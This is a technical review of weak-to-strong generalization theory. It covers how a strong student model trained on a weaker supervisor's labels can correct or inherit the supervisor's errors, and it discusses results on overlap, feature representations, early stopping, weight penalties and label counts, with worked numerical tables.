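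This adds something that Theorem 4.1 doesn't show about very weak supervisors. As a supervisor loses the ability to use a pattern, inputs that depended on that pattern for a reliable label move from the overlapping group to the hard-only group. The student then has fewer reliable examples and more guesses to learn from. A stronger student can have the opposite effect, because it may find a usable hard pattern in inputs that previously offered only an easy one. Widening the gap would therefore reduce overlap at one end and increase it at the other. (This is an inference from the model. The experiments changed the data and left the pair of models fixed.)

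In the main experiments, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised a linear classifier on Llama3 8B's features across 19 language datasets. Shin and colleagues couldn't observe the patterns directly, so they estimated which inputs contained both. They labeled inputs as hard-only if the supervisor was least confident on them. They labeled the remaining inputs as overlapping if their features most resembled those of a hard-only input. They then built training sets in which the share of overlapping inputs ranged from 0% to 100%.

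The student's accuracy generally rose with the overlap share. It could fall below the supervisor's accuracy when there was too little overlap and approach the ceiling when there was enough. The same range of outcomes appeared on nine further datasets where hand-written rules provided the labels.

Some of the improvement in this comparison could come from cleaner labels alone. The non-overlapping inputs include those on which the supervisor was least confident, so a higher share of overlapping inputs probably also means fewer wrong labels.

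Shin and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment, in which they generated the patterns themselves and so didn't have to detect overlap. They kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only training inputs and added overlapping ones five at a time. Most of the student's improvement came on hard-only test inputs. When there were few overlapping inputs, the student was less accurate than its supervisor on easy-only test inputs, because bad labels on other inputs had misled it. It came close to the supervisor's accuracy as more were added.

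Changing the training data can also change the overlap, even if both models stay the same. Shin and colleagues gave an algorithm two data sources, with estimated overlap shares of 90% and 10%, and let it learn which to sample. On two datasets they highlight, students trained on the data it chose did better than students trained on random samples from both sources. They warn that this improvement won't occur where overlap is rare or hard to detect.

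### Does it help to trust only some labels?

If a supervisor keeps only the labels most likely to be right, it lowers its error but also reduces its coverage. The selection experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore test the coverage account indirectly. On chess, their weakest supervisor was right on only 6.9% of test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels their filter kept were correct. In the terms of Theorem 4.1, filtering lowers the supervisor's error from around 0.93 to around 0.05.

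The theorem requires an error below 1/2, so it doesn't cover the unfiltered case. The largest Qwen3 student still learned a good deal from the unfiltered labels, so this condition clearly isn't necessary for learning. In chess, unlike in a yes/no task, most labels can be wrong without agreeing on any particular wrong move.

The filter mostly kept easier puzzles, so it covered the task unevenly. Qwen3-14B still did better on held-out puzzles after training on the filtered labels than on the same number of correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. This fits the idea that a student can extend what it learns from a well-labelled region to the rest of the task.

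Other results fit less well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained students on the filtered puzzles with every label replaced by the official answer:

| Chess accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
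| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

For the 14-billion-parameter student, the filtered puzzles were better training material even when all labels were correct. Fewer label errors can't explain that, and neither can difficulty, since easier puzzles with unfiltered labels made this student worse. For the two middle sizes, filtered puzzles with correct labels did slightly worse than random ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filtered examples pushed the model's weights in more similar directions during training. This may be part of the explanation, but the theorems don't include this effect.

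The growing penalty factor suggests that selection should help most with the weakest supervisors. On the AIME mathematics problems, selection added 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 points for the same student with its three supervisors, from weakest to strongest. These gains don't show the predicted pattern, but all three supervisors are too inaccurate for the theorem to apply.

Lower coverage also doesn't help unless the supervisor abstains on the right inputs. When the chess filter used the supervisor's own confidence, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 37.5%, slightly less than with random labels. The better filter needed correct labels from related data. Each comparison used the same number of training examples, so it doesn't measure what a developer loses by discarding most of the labels. In a separate test with a 10% limit on wrong labels, the filter kept only 16.1% of the pool.

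On balance, these experiments support the claim that accurate labels on part of a task can be enough. They are weak evidence for the mechanism because Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not measure expansion or the students' consistency across neighbours.

### Is correction only underfitting?

Lang and colleagues argue that a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes because it can't fit them without making other mistakes. The objection that this is just underfitting is partly right for labelled inputs, because a student can correct a wrong label only by failing to fit it.

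Still, underfitting alone doesn't produce corrections. A student could disagree with the same number of labels at random and end up less accurate than its supervisor. Expansion and robustness help predict which labels the student will disagree with. On the labelled negative reviews, the student disagreed with about as many labels as the supervisor had got wrong, and its low error means most of those disagreements were corrections.

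The objection is weaker still for unlabelled inputs. A second version of the coverage theorem uses only correctly labelled neighbours:

student error ≤ r′ + max(q, misfit / (c × (1 − a)))

With zero misfit, the bound is r′ + q, so a student could in principle copy every label and still do well where the supervisor abstained. But this version is much looser in practice. The IMDb figures give bounds of about 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, both worse than guessing.

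The theory doesn't explain why a student would be consistent across neighbours. Lang and colleagues allow that the cause may lie in the representation or in the training process, and their bounds take the consistency as given. The bounds also compare student and supervisor over all inputs, including new ones, while training measures misfit on a finite sample. A student could fit every label in that sample exactly and still correctly disagree with its supervisor on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. The usual argument for generalizing from training data to new data doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that misfit is similar on both.

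## Which supervisor errors does the student inherit?

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) explains benign overfitting by separating features that carry over to new inputs from features that only help to memorise the training set. The student and supervisor it analyses are both linear functions of frozen features, fitted by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

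### Principal features and the prediction gap

Xue and colleagues split each model's representation into a principal part and a remainder. The principal part consists of directions in which the training examples vary in much the same way as inputs in general, so the model can reliably estimate the weights on these directions. In the case that matters for overfitting, the remainder contains very many directions with little variance in each, and every example has a nearly unique pattern across them.

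These patterns make memorisation possible. Suppose the principal features give a prediction of 0.6 for a training example whose weak label is 1.1. Training can make up the difference with weights that respond to that example's pattern in the remainder. Other training examples and new inputs have almost unrelated patterns, so their predictions barely change.

The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the weakly trained student's predictions and the ceiling model's predictions on new inputs. It measures how much the student loses by learning from weak labels. If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the prediction gap nearly equals the student's error. With small penalties and well-behaved features, the student's error is roughly the prediction gap plus the ceiling model's error.

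The main theorem (Theorem 3.8) gives, for large samples,

prediction gap ≈ (1/n) × ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖²

Here y lists the true labels of the n examples used to train the student. P_w keeps the part of y that the supervisor's principal features can express, so (I − P_w) y is the part they miss. P_s then keeps the part of this remainder that the student's principal features can express. The penalties also make both operations shrink their results somewhat. The student therefore falls short of its ceiling where its principal features can express a part of y that the supervisor's cannot.

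Li and Cai's exact formula for unlimited data also separates the error the student inherits from the error it filters out, but it takes the supervisor's error as given. The theorem here traces that error back to the supervisor's representation, and it holds even when the student has memorised its training labels.

### One error copied, another fitted harmlessly

Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose true answer, y, varies around zero with variance 1. The student has one principal feature, which is y itself. The supervisor also has one, but it mixes y with an irrelevant quantity ζ:

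supervisor's feature = √0.6 × y + √0.4 × ζ

Both models have a large remainder of pure noise. The supervisor's best prediction from its feature is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is therefore 0.4y − 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

During training, the student reproduces these labels almost exactly. It fits 0.6y with its principal feature and memorises the ζ part with its other features. The memorised part has almost no effect on new inputs, so the student predicts 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. It therefore inherits the supervisor's underestimate of y but not its reliance on ζ.

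The student's misfit is close to zero on the training examples but 0.24 on new inputs, which equals its gain. A developer who measured misfit on the training set would wrongly expect no gain.

In the same example, a worse supervisor produces a worse student, even when the gain grows. Let η be the share of y in the supervisor's feature, which was 0.6 above. The supervisor's error is 1 − η, the student's error is (1 − η)², the gain is η(1 − η) and PGR is η. Reducing η from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the gain from 0.09 to 0.25, but it also raises the student's error from 0.01 to 0.25. Reducing η below 0.5 lowers the gain and raises the student's error further.

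A richer student can also do worse. If pretraining had given the student a second principal feature for ζ, it would copy the supervisor's whole error of 0.40 and gain nothing. Memorising ζ is harmless only because the student cannot reliably recognise it in new inputs. Overfitting can also be harmful for other reasons. *From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a small nonlinear student and finds that the outcome depends on the amount of data.

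### Noise that the student can average away

The supervisor in that example relies on ζ no matter how many labels it learns from. Dong and colleagues instead study errors that arise by chance, when random noise in the supervisor's training labels distorts its weights. They assume that both models can express the task almost exactly, so noise causes most of the error.

For example, they describe two models that identify a car's brand. The supervisor uses the car's design, which takes many features to describe, and the student uses the logo, which takes few. Noise in the supervisor's training labels causes it to misjudge some designs. These mistakes are almost unrelated to the logo, so for the student they act like random label errors, which largely cancel out over many examples.

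The amount of cancellation depends on the models' intrinsic dimensions, d_s for the student and d_w for the supervisor, and on their overlap. The overlap counts the feature directions that the two models share, with partly aligned directions counting as fractions. With Gaussian features, n noisy labels for the supervisor and N weak labels for the student, the errors due to noise are

supervisor: σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

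student: σ² × [overlap + (d_s / N) × (d_w − overlap)] / (n − d_w − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. In the shared directions, the student inherits the supervisor's noise in full, and more weak labels do not help. In the supervisor's other directions, only a fraction d_s/N of the noise gets through.

The table applies these formulas with n = 401 and N = 10,000. Errors are in multiples of σ² and leave out the small approximation errors.

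| | d_s | d_w | Overlap | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap | 100 | 200 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| High overlap | 100 | 200 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| More compact student | 50 | 200 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| More complex supervisor | 100 | 300 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 2.87 | 0.96 |

A student with a high overlap still beats its supervisor, but its error would be lower, at 0.33, if it learned directly from the supervisor's 401 noisy labels. The more complex supervisor in the last row more than doubles the student's error, yet gain and PGR are both higher than in the first row.

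A low intrinsic dimension helps the student because it reduces the fraction d_s/N and limits the overlap, which cannot exceed d_s. Even if all 100 of the student's directions were among the supervisor's 200, the student would inherit only about half the noise.

Whether stronger models are more compact has to be tested empirically. *What Makes a Strong Model?* compares five pretrained image models and finds that those with better task performance needed fewer dimensions to retain 90% of it. Dong and colleagues cite similar findings for language tasks. But they expect stronger models to be less compact where missing features cause most of the error, since a model may then be stronger because it has more features.

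Another experiment tested the theory by estimating people's ages from photographs. The student used features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. The supervisors were five older image networks of different sizes. PGR tended to be higher when the supervisor had a higher intrinsic dimension than the student and when the measured overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension.

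This is only weak evidence about overlap. The models' feature lists can differ in length, so Dong and colleagues aligned them with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. A random rotation discards any information about which features correspond. On average, the result depends only on the two intrinsic dimensions and the length of the longer list, so it would be the same whether or not the models had learned similar features.

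A more direct test added random noise to the age labels. PGR rose with the amount of noise, as the theory predicts, but the students did not necessarily become more accurate.

### Which imperfect labels suit a student best

Imperfect labels can also help by offsetting the student's own weaknesses. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) works out which labels would give the lowest error for a student with more features than training examples. The student fits every label exactly, with the smallest weights that allow it.

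Such a student makes errors even when its labels are correct. It learns only a share k of the true weight in each direction, and k is larger in directions where the inputs vary more. The part it fails to learn also interferes with what it learns elsewhere, much as random noise would.

Now suppose the supervisor multiplies the true weight in one direction by b, so that b = 1 is correct and b = 0 leaves the direction out. As a fraction of the true signal in that direction, the resulting error is

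(1 − kb)² + [Ω / (1 − Ω)] × (1 − k)² × b²

where Ω is the average of k over all directions, weighted by k itself. The first term is the signal that the student fails to reproduce, and the second is the interference. Raising b makes up for incomplete learning but increases interference. The table shows the best compromise when Ω = 0.5.

| Share learned, k | Best value of b | Error with correct labels | Error if the supervisor omits the direction |
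|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 1 |

The best labels overstate directions that the student learns well and understate those that it learns badly. In the last row, the student would do better with a supervisor that ignored the direction than with one that labeled it correctly. Ildiz and colleagues prove that if the supervisor can only keep or omit each direction, it should omit those where (1 − k)² is at least 1 − Ω. For instance, if the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², the best supervisor uses about as many features as the student has examples.

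They present this as a way for weak-to-strong training to succeed, because a supervisor with fewer features can produce a better student than correct labels do. But this student is less accurate than its supervisor, so the gain is negative. Both models miss the whole signal in the omitted directions, and only the supervisor is exactly right in the others. The supervisor is weak only in its number of features, because the theorem assumes that it has learned their weights from unlimited data.

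The benefit also disappears, and correct labels are best, if the student has more examples than features or if its features all have the same variance. When the features' variances and the signal both follow power laws, even ideal labels do not change the rate at which the student's error falls as it gets more examples. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reports better rates in a different setting, with random features and a penalty on large weights, but it also identifies conditions where the student does not beat its supervisor.

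Ildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image model on labels from three much smaller networks and found the more familiar pattern, in which the student beat each supervisor but never did as well as it did with correct labels. They attribute this to the supervisors not selecting features in the way the theory requires. There is no particular reason to expect an ordinary weak model to omit exactly the features that its student learns badly.

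### How difference can both help and hurt

Dong and colleagues conclude that differences between the two models help, while Xue and colleagues trace the student's losses to a difference between them. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of mismatch. The student benefits when the supervisor has feature directions that the student lacks, because the student mostly does not inherit the noise in those directions. It loses when the supervisor cannot express part of the truth that the student could have learned.

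P_w and P_s describe which patterns of answers each model can produce, regardless of the features it uses. Two models can therefore use very different features without any loss of knowledge. In the car example, design and logo both identify the brand, so the supervisor can express everything the student needs to learn. Missing knowledge then adds nothing to the prediction gap, and the different features still filter out noise.

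*What Makes a Strong Model?* includes both effects in a single bound. The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in directions it has learned, and much less in directions it has barely begun to learn. More weak labels can help average out this noise. The part of the truth that only the student can express adds a separate error, which remains even with unlimited weak labels because none of them contain that part.

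That separate error leaves the student short of its ceiling, but need not make it less accurate than a less capable student. Suppose the supervisor misses a direction with a squared signal of 1 and makes a further error of 0.5 that the student filters out. A student that cannot express the missing direction has an error of 1, which is also its ceiling error, so its PGR is 1. A student that can express the direction has a ceiling error of 0 but learns nothing about that direction from the labels. Its error is also 1, but its PGR is only 0.33 because its ceiling error is lower.

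In simulations by Dong and colleagues, label noise can hide the effect of what the supervisor doesn't know. In the low-overlap version, the supervisor lacks the student's 90 highest-variance directions, which carry about four fifths of the true signal. The student still beats the supervisor easily, because the label noise has a variance of 0.01, while the whole signal, going by the published set-up, has a variance of only about 0.0003. With the sample sizes in the table above, a model that always answered zero would beat both the student and the supervisor. The simulations therefore test noise filtering well, but not whether the student learns the task. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise to about the size of the approximation errors, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

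Filtering also helps less when the supervisor's training has already reduced its noise. Moniri and Hassani prove this for a supervisor and student that use the same equal-variance features and are both trained with a penalty on large weights. The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was smaller than optimal, whatever penalty the student uses.

None of these filtering mechanisms can supply knowledge that the weak labels lack. The student might already have some of that knowledge from pretraining, but the three main analyses in this section exclude that possibility because they fit the student's task weights from scratch.

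### Widening the gap in each analysis

In the analysis by Xue and colleagues, a stronger student can express more of the truth, while in the one by Dong and colleagues, it needs fewer directions to express it. The table shows the direction of each effect when everything else stays fixed. It assumes that the student already beats its supervisor, except in the rows for Ildiz and colleagues.

| Analysis | Change that widens the gap | Student error | Gain | PGR |
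|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Student can express more truth that the supervisor also captures well | Falls | Rises | Can rise or fall |
| Xue and colleagues | Student can express more truth that the supervisor misses | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |
| Xue and colleagues | Supervisor's feature contains less of the truth, as in the y and ζ example | Rises | Rises, then falls | Falls |
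| Dong and colleagues | Student has fewer directions and less overlap | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Dong and colleagues | Supervisor has more directions, with the same overlap | Rises | Rises | Rises if weak labels are plentiful |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Student has more features | No fixed direction | No fixed direction | No fixed direction |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Supervisor omits more features, starting with those the student learns worst | Falls, then rises | Rises but stays negative | Not meaningful when the supervisor beats the ceiling |

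## How do training length and the number of weak labels change the answer?

Most of the students described so far trained until they fitted their labels as well as they could. If such a student can represent everything its supervisor does and has enough weak labels, it copies the supervisor, and a larger capability gap doesn't help. But real training stops at some point, often penalizes large weights, and uses a limited number of labels. Any of these limits can keep a very flexible student from copying, and some analyses explain the student's gain over its supervisor by such limits alone.

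### A very wide student that stops early

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a supervisor and a student that differ only in width. Each is a network with one hidden layer, where every unit applies a fixed function to a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Training fits only the weights on the units' outputs, so the units act as random features.

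The supervisor has few units but is trained as well as they allow, as if on unlimited correct labels, so all its error comes from its narrowness. The student has far more units (infinitely many in the proofs) and could represent the supervisor's function exactly. It starts from zero and trains on unlimited weak labels. Medvedev and colleagues regard this as a stricter test than the misfit theorem, where a student that cannot fit its supervisor may be different rather than stronger.

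The student's progress has an exact formula. Any function of the inputs splits into independent directions, some of which the network's features express strongly and others faintly. If direction k has strength λ_k, then after training time t the student has learned this share of the supervisor's function in that direction:

1 − e^(−λ_k t)

During training, the student learns strong directions first. If the true function lies in those directions and most of the supervisor's error lies in weak ones, then for a time the student has learned the true function but very little of the error. A narrow supervisor's error does tend to lie in weak directions, because each of its few units mixes many directions and it cannot use the strong ones without picking up some of the weak ones.

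As a small example, suppose the truth lies in one strong direction with a mean square of 1, so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Let the supervisor's error be L. The supervisor is already the best fit available to it, so rescaling its answers cannot reduce its error. This means its weight on the true direction must be 1 − L. The missing weight of L contributes L² to the error, and noise in other directions contributes the remaining L(1 − L). A student that learned the supervisor's weight on the true direction but none of its noise would have an error of L².

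The table applies the formula to two supervisors, assuming that the student learns the noise directions 100 times more slowly than the true direction. The ceiling error is zero because this student would be exactly right after enough training on correct labels.

| Training time | Student error, supervisor error 0.10 | PGR | Student error, supervisor error 0.40 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | −0.86 | 0.385 | 0.04 |
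| 5 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 0.164 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.54 | 0.256 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |

With the same two models, the student can recover most of the gap or none of it. The weaker supervisor gives the higher PGR at training time 1, but the stronger one does by time 5. The student's error is lower with the stronger supervisor in every row.

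The late decline also resembles what Burns and colleagues saw at wide gaps, where accuracy could fall within the first pass through the data. The student in this model also never trains on the same example twice. Its error rises by L(1 − L) from its lowest possible value to the end of training, so the rise is larger for weaker supervisors, up to a supervisor error L of 0.5.

### How far the student can get ahead

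Medvedev and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged, the student's error divided by the supervisor's goes to zero as the supervisor gets wider. PGR therefore approaches 1. The proof requires the true function to be a polynomial with only even powers, possibly plus a linear term. If the features also behave like Gaussian variables with matching statistics, the student's error is at most about L^1.49. For networks with linear units and inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, they prove an exponent of 2 without that assumption.

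In their ReLU simulations, students did slightly better than the theorem predicts. With 32 inputs, a student of 16,384 units and supervisors of 16 to 256 units, the student's lowest error followed 1.18 × L^1.85. For linear networks, it followed 1.12 × L^2.03. These errors were measured at the best stopping time, which can't be identified without knowing the truth. ReLU students that kept training ended up with the same error as their supervisors.

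An exponent above 1 helps most when the supervisor is already good, since squaring 0.1 removes 90% of the error and squaring 0.9 removes only 10%. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no stopping time can do much better than squaring. Again with the truth scaled to a mean square of 1,

student error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾ L²

Under the bound, the student's error is at least 0.65 when the supervisor's error is 0.9, at least 0.19 when it is 0.5, and at least 0.009 when it is 0.1. The bound allows the largest gain, about 0.33, when the supervisor's error is about 0.67, which would leave the student with an error of about 0.33. So the largest possible gain requires a poor supervisor, as in several earlier models.

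The bound holds for any student features, so a better representation cannot bring the error below it. It also limits bootstrapping. A chain of any length, with any features and stopping times, ends with an error of at least (1 − √(1 − L))². For L = 0.5 that is 0.086, compared with 0.19 for a single step.

The bound requires that scaling down the supervisor's answers would not reduce its error. A model that has overfitted a small noisy dataset fails this condition, and its student may do better.

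Burns and colleagues did not find a PGR near 1. Medvedev and colleagues address this with a linear example in which the supervisor's error, L, stays constant however wide the supervisor gets. They prove that the student's error is at most 100 × L². This guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor only when L is below 0.01, so it does little to explain the results on language tasks.

### Which targets allow the full improvement?

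Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive formulas for the student's error at every stopping time in the same model. They sort the components of a function by degree, a measure of complexity. Degree-1 components are linear, degree-2 components involve products of two inputs, and so on. The student learns low-degree components first. Its error splits into a bias, which falls during training as the student learns the truth, and a variance, which rises as it learns quirks of the supervisor's random features.

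For ReLU networks and a target function of a single degree, the student can reach the full quadratic improvement if the supervisor has enough units to learn that degree and the student stops training after learning it. The student must stop well before it reaches the degrees at the edge of the supervisor's capacity, where the supervisor's errors are concentrated.

The table applies their results to a true function of degree 2. With d inputs, the two supervisors have about d³ and d⁵ units. The entries show how errors shrink as d grows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

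| Student stops after learning | Supervisor with d³ units (error 1/d) | Supervisor with d⁵ units (error 1/d³) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | Does not shrink | Does not shrink |
| Degree 2 | 1/d² | 1/d⁶ |
| Degree 4 | 1/d | 1/d⁵ |
| Degree 6 | 1/d | 1/d³ |

Beyond degree 1, ReLU features contain only even degrees. The stronger supervisor produces a better student and leaves more room for error in the stopping time. Its student can train as far as degree 4 and still be far ahead, while the weaker supervisor's student has lost its advantage by then. Widening the gap by shrinking the supervisor would therefore require choosing the stopping time more carefully.

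Targets that mix degrees are harder. Suppose the target has a degree-4 part whose share of the target's mean square is proportional to 1/d. The supervisor with d³ units cannot learn that part, and no stopping time makes the student better than the supervisor by more than a constant factor. The supervisor's error goes to zero as d grows, but only because the part it misses gets smaller.

With d⁵ units, the supervisor can learn both parts. But if the degree-4 part is very small, with a share of about 1/d⁵, the student's best error is 1/d⁵ rather than the 1/d⁶ that squaring would give, because by the time the student has learned that part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's errors. More generally, Oliveira and Paquette show that if the supervisor can learn every degree in the target, any student that stops between the target's highest degree and the supervisor's capacity can achieve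 some polynomial improvement.

These results depend on the Gaussian assumption and on large-d approximations to the errors, which agree closely with the simulations. The theory also assumes an infinitely wide student, so it doesn't show whether increasing the student's width would help.

### Using a penalty instead of a stopping time

A penalty on large weights can limit a student in a similar way. Moniri and Hassani prove that when both models use the same equal-variance features, the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small.

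For example, suppose the true weights have a squared length of 1, the label noise has a variance of 0.5, and the supervisor has twice as many correct labels as features. A supervisor trained without a penalty has an error of 0.5. A student with unlimited weak labels and penalty λ divides all the supervisor's weights by 1 + λ. This shrinks both signal and noise, but it can reduce the error because the noise made the weights too large overall. The best student penalty is 0.5, which lowers the error to 0.33, and any penalty between 0 and 2 gives some improvement.

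The supervisor could also have been trained with a penalty. With the best penalty, 0.25 in this example, its error would have been 0.28, which is lower than the best student's error. No student trained on its labels could then improve on it by this mechanism. Some of the gain in a weak-to-strong experiment may therefore come from a badly tuned supervisor, and a developer would do better to tune the supervisor before measuring the gain.

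The number of weak labels changes which penalties let the student outperform its supervisor. When the supervisor's penalty was too small, a student with more labels than features always does better if its own penalty is small enough. A student with fewer labels than features also loses part of the supervisor's signal, and it needs a penalty within an intermediate range to do better. That range may not exist if the supervisor's penalty was only slightly too small.

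A better representation relaxes these limits. In a second setting, the student's penalty is much lighter along one direction that it learned in pretraining. The extra benefit grows with the square of the correlation between that direction and the truth. With a high enough correlation, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, whereas with a low one it cannot, however its own penalty is set. So in this model a capability gap matters, but only if it consists of features that suit the task. (Moniri and Hassani also study students that change their features during fine-tuning.)

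### Near-random supervisors with many labels

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a supervisor barely better than guessing can be useful in classification, even though the quadratic limit suggests it would be useless.

In the main setting, the task is a yes/no question whose answer depends on a single hidden direction among very many features. The supervisor learns from n correct labels, then labels a much larger set, and the student fits all those labels exactly. The student could represent the supervisor's function exactly, but it has an advantage because its features vary more strongly along a group of directions that includes the true one.

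As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%. The student also ends up guessing if the number of weak labels grows too slowly relative to n, but its accuracy approaches 100% if the number grows fast enough. In some cases, the same strong model would have failed if it had trained directly on the n correct labels, so many very poor labels were more useful than a smaller number of perfect ones.

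More weak labels help the student roughly as more votes help a majority reach the right answer. If each vote is right 51% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the right answer leads by an average of 2 after 100 votes, and chance variation of about 10 easily hides that lead. After a million votes, the average lead is 20,000 and the variation is only about 1,000. The supervisor's mistakes follow from its features, so they are not independent, but they are spread so thinly over so many directions that the student's fit mostly averages them out.

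This does not contradict the limit that Medvedev and colleagues prove, because their limit concerns squared error and this result concerns accuracy. A very weak supervisor can be good enough by one measure and not by the other. In the earlier example with a single true direction, suppose the supervisor's squared error is 0.99. Its weight on the true direction is then 0.01, and the rest of its answer is noise. If all the quantities are Gaussian, its answers have the right sign 53% of the time. A student that keeps only the true direction gives answers that are 1% of the correct size, so its squared error is still 0.98. But those answers always have the right sign, so its accuracy on a yes/no question is 100%.

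### Can there be too many weak labels?

More weak labels help a student by averaging out the chance variation in its training, but they also let it learn more of the supervisor's function, including the errors.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* separates these effects for linear students that see each weak label once. If k is the number of directions the student has learned, the noise it inherits is, up to constants and logarithms,

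k / N + (k₀ / k)^(2a) × V

Here N is the number of correct labels the supervisor learned from, k₀ is the number of the student's directions that the task needs, and V is the supervisor's total noise. The student's k-th direction has strength 1/k^a, so a larger a means the directions weaken faster. The first term is the noise in the directions the student has learned, and the second is the noise that leaks through the ones it hasn't. As the student learns more directions, the first term grows and the second shrinks.

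With N = 10,000, a = 1.5 and V = 0.046, a student learning a task that needs 10 directions inherits the least noise, about 0.005, when it has learned about 34 directions. If the student represents the same task in 5 directions, the minimum is lower, at 0.003, and comes sooner, at about 20 directions. Once both students have learned 100 directions, each has inherited noise of 0.010, and the more compact representation has lost its advantage. In the paper's simulations, early stopping also mattered most for tasks that needed few directions.

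The number of directions the student learns, k, depends on the number of weak labels multiplied by the step size (how far training moves the weights for each example). Adding labels at a fixed step size pushes the student towards copying the weak labels. If the developer also reduces the step size, k can stay constant, and the extra labels then only reduce chance variation.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* first studies a model with no penalty and no early stopping, so only a shortage of weak labels can keep the student from copying its supervisor. Both fit linear functions of the same features by the same rule. A student with at least as many weak labels as features copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's function that its examples span, which favours directions where the inputs vary most. The self-training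 chains that Wu, Yang and Sun describe improve for the same reason.

The student can win despite having no advantage in capability. In simulations with 400 features and 200 noisy but otherwise correct labels for the supervisor, the outcome depended on how quickly the features' variances fell and on the noise:

- With the i-th variance equal to 1/i^1.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, the student lost with fewer than about 17 weak labels and won with more, though its lead shrank to nothing as the number approached 400.
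- With variances of 1/i^2.2 and the same noise, it needed about 38.
- With variances of 1/i^2.2 and a noise variance of 2, it won with one or two labels, lost with 3 to 29, and won again above that. (The first win means little, because this supervisor was so noisy that always answering zero would have beaten it.)

If all features had the same variance, the student would never outperform its teacher, because losing random directions would remove signal and noise in equal proportion.

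The distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues suggest an upper limit for language models too. The researchers observed the pattern but did not derive a threshold, so the linear model is only a possible explanation.

Not all linear models have an upper limit on the useful number of weak labels. In Dong and colleagues' formula, extra weak labels never hurt, because the student uses few directions and so already keeps out much of the noise. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the study of improved scaling laws in random-feature ridge regression mentioned earlier also finds that more labels and more features generally help when the penalty is tuned to them.

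### The best student width for a given number of labels

The second model in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lets both the student's width and the number of weak labels vary. It uses the linear networks of Medvedev and colleagues but trains the student to convergence. The supervisor is again the best predictor its random features allow, and there is no label noise.

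The table shows which student widths beat the supervisor, according to the formulas, in one of the paper's test cases. That case has 400 inputs, 20 of which carry the signal, and a supervisor of width 16.

| Weak labels | Student widths that beat the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 40 | None |
| 50 | Above 220 |
| 100 | 30 to 40, and above 240 |
| 200 | 25 to 95, and above 430 |
| 300 | 25 to 145, and above 630 |
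| 800 | 25 to 395 |

Every successful student in this model is wider than the supervisor, so some capability gap is necessary. How large it should be depends on the number of weak labels. With 50 labels, a developer needs a student at least 14 times as wide as the supervisor. With 800 labels, a developer should avoid students more than about 25 times as wide, because those wider than 400 just copy the supervisor. With 200 labels, students of width 60 and 500 succeed, but one of width 300 fails.

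The failures in the middle rows occur around the point where the student has about as many features as labels. There it can only just fit every label, so its weights become unstable and its error rises sharply. Narrower students avoid this because they cannot fit all the labels. Much wider students can fit them in many ways, and choosing the fit with the smallest weights keeps the result stable.

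Adding weak labels can therefore turn a helpful capability gap into a harmful one and back again, even though neither model changes. A student of width 300 outperforms its supervisor with about 45 to 133 weak labels, does worse with 133 to 609, and outperforms it again with more.

The formulas give only the sign of the gain, and they are exact only for very large networks. They matched simulations of this size well, except near the unstable point. The gains are limited because 16 features cannot span 20 signal directions, and the student has no other source for the missing part. These specific widths will not carry over to language models.

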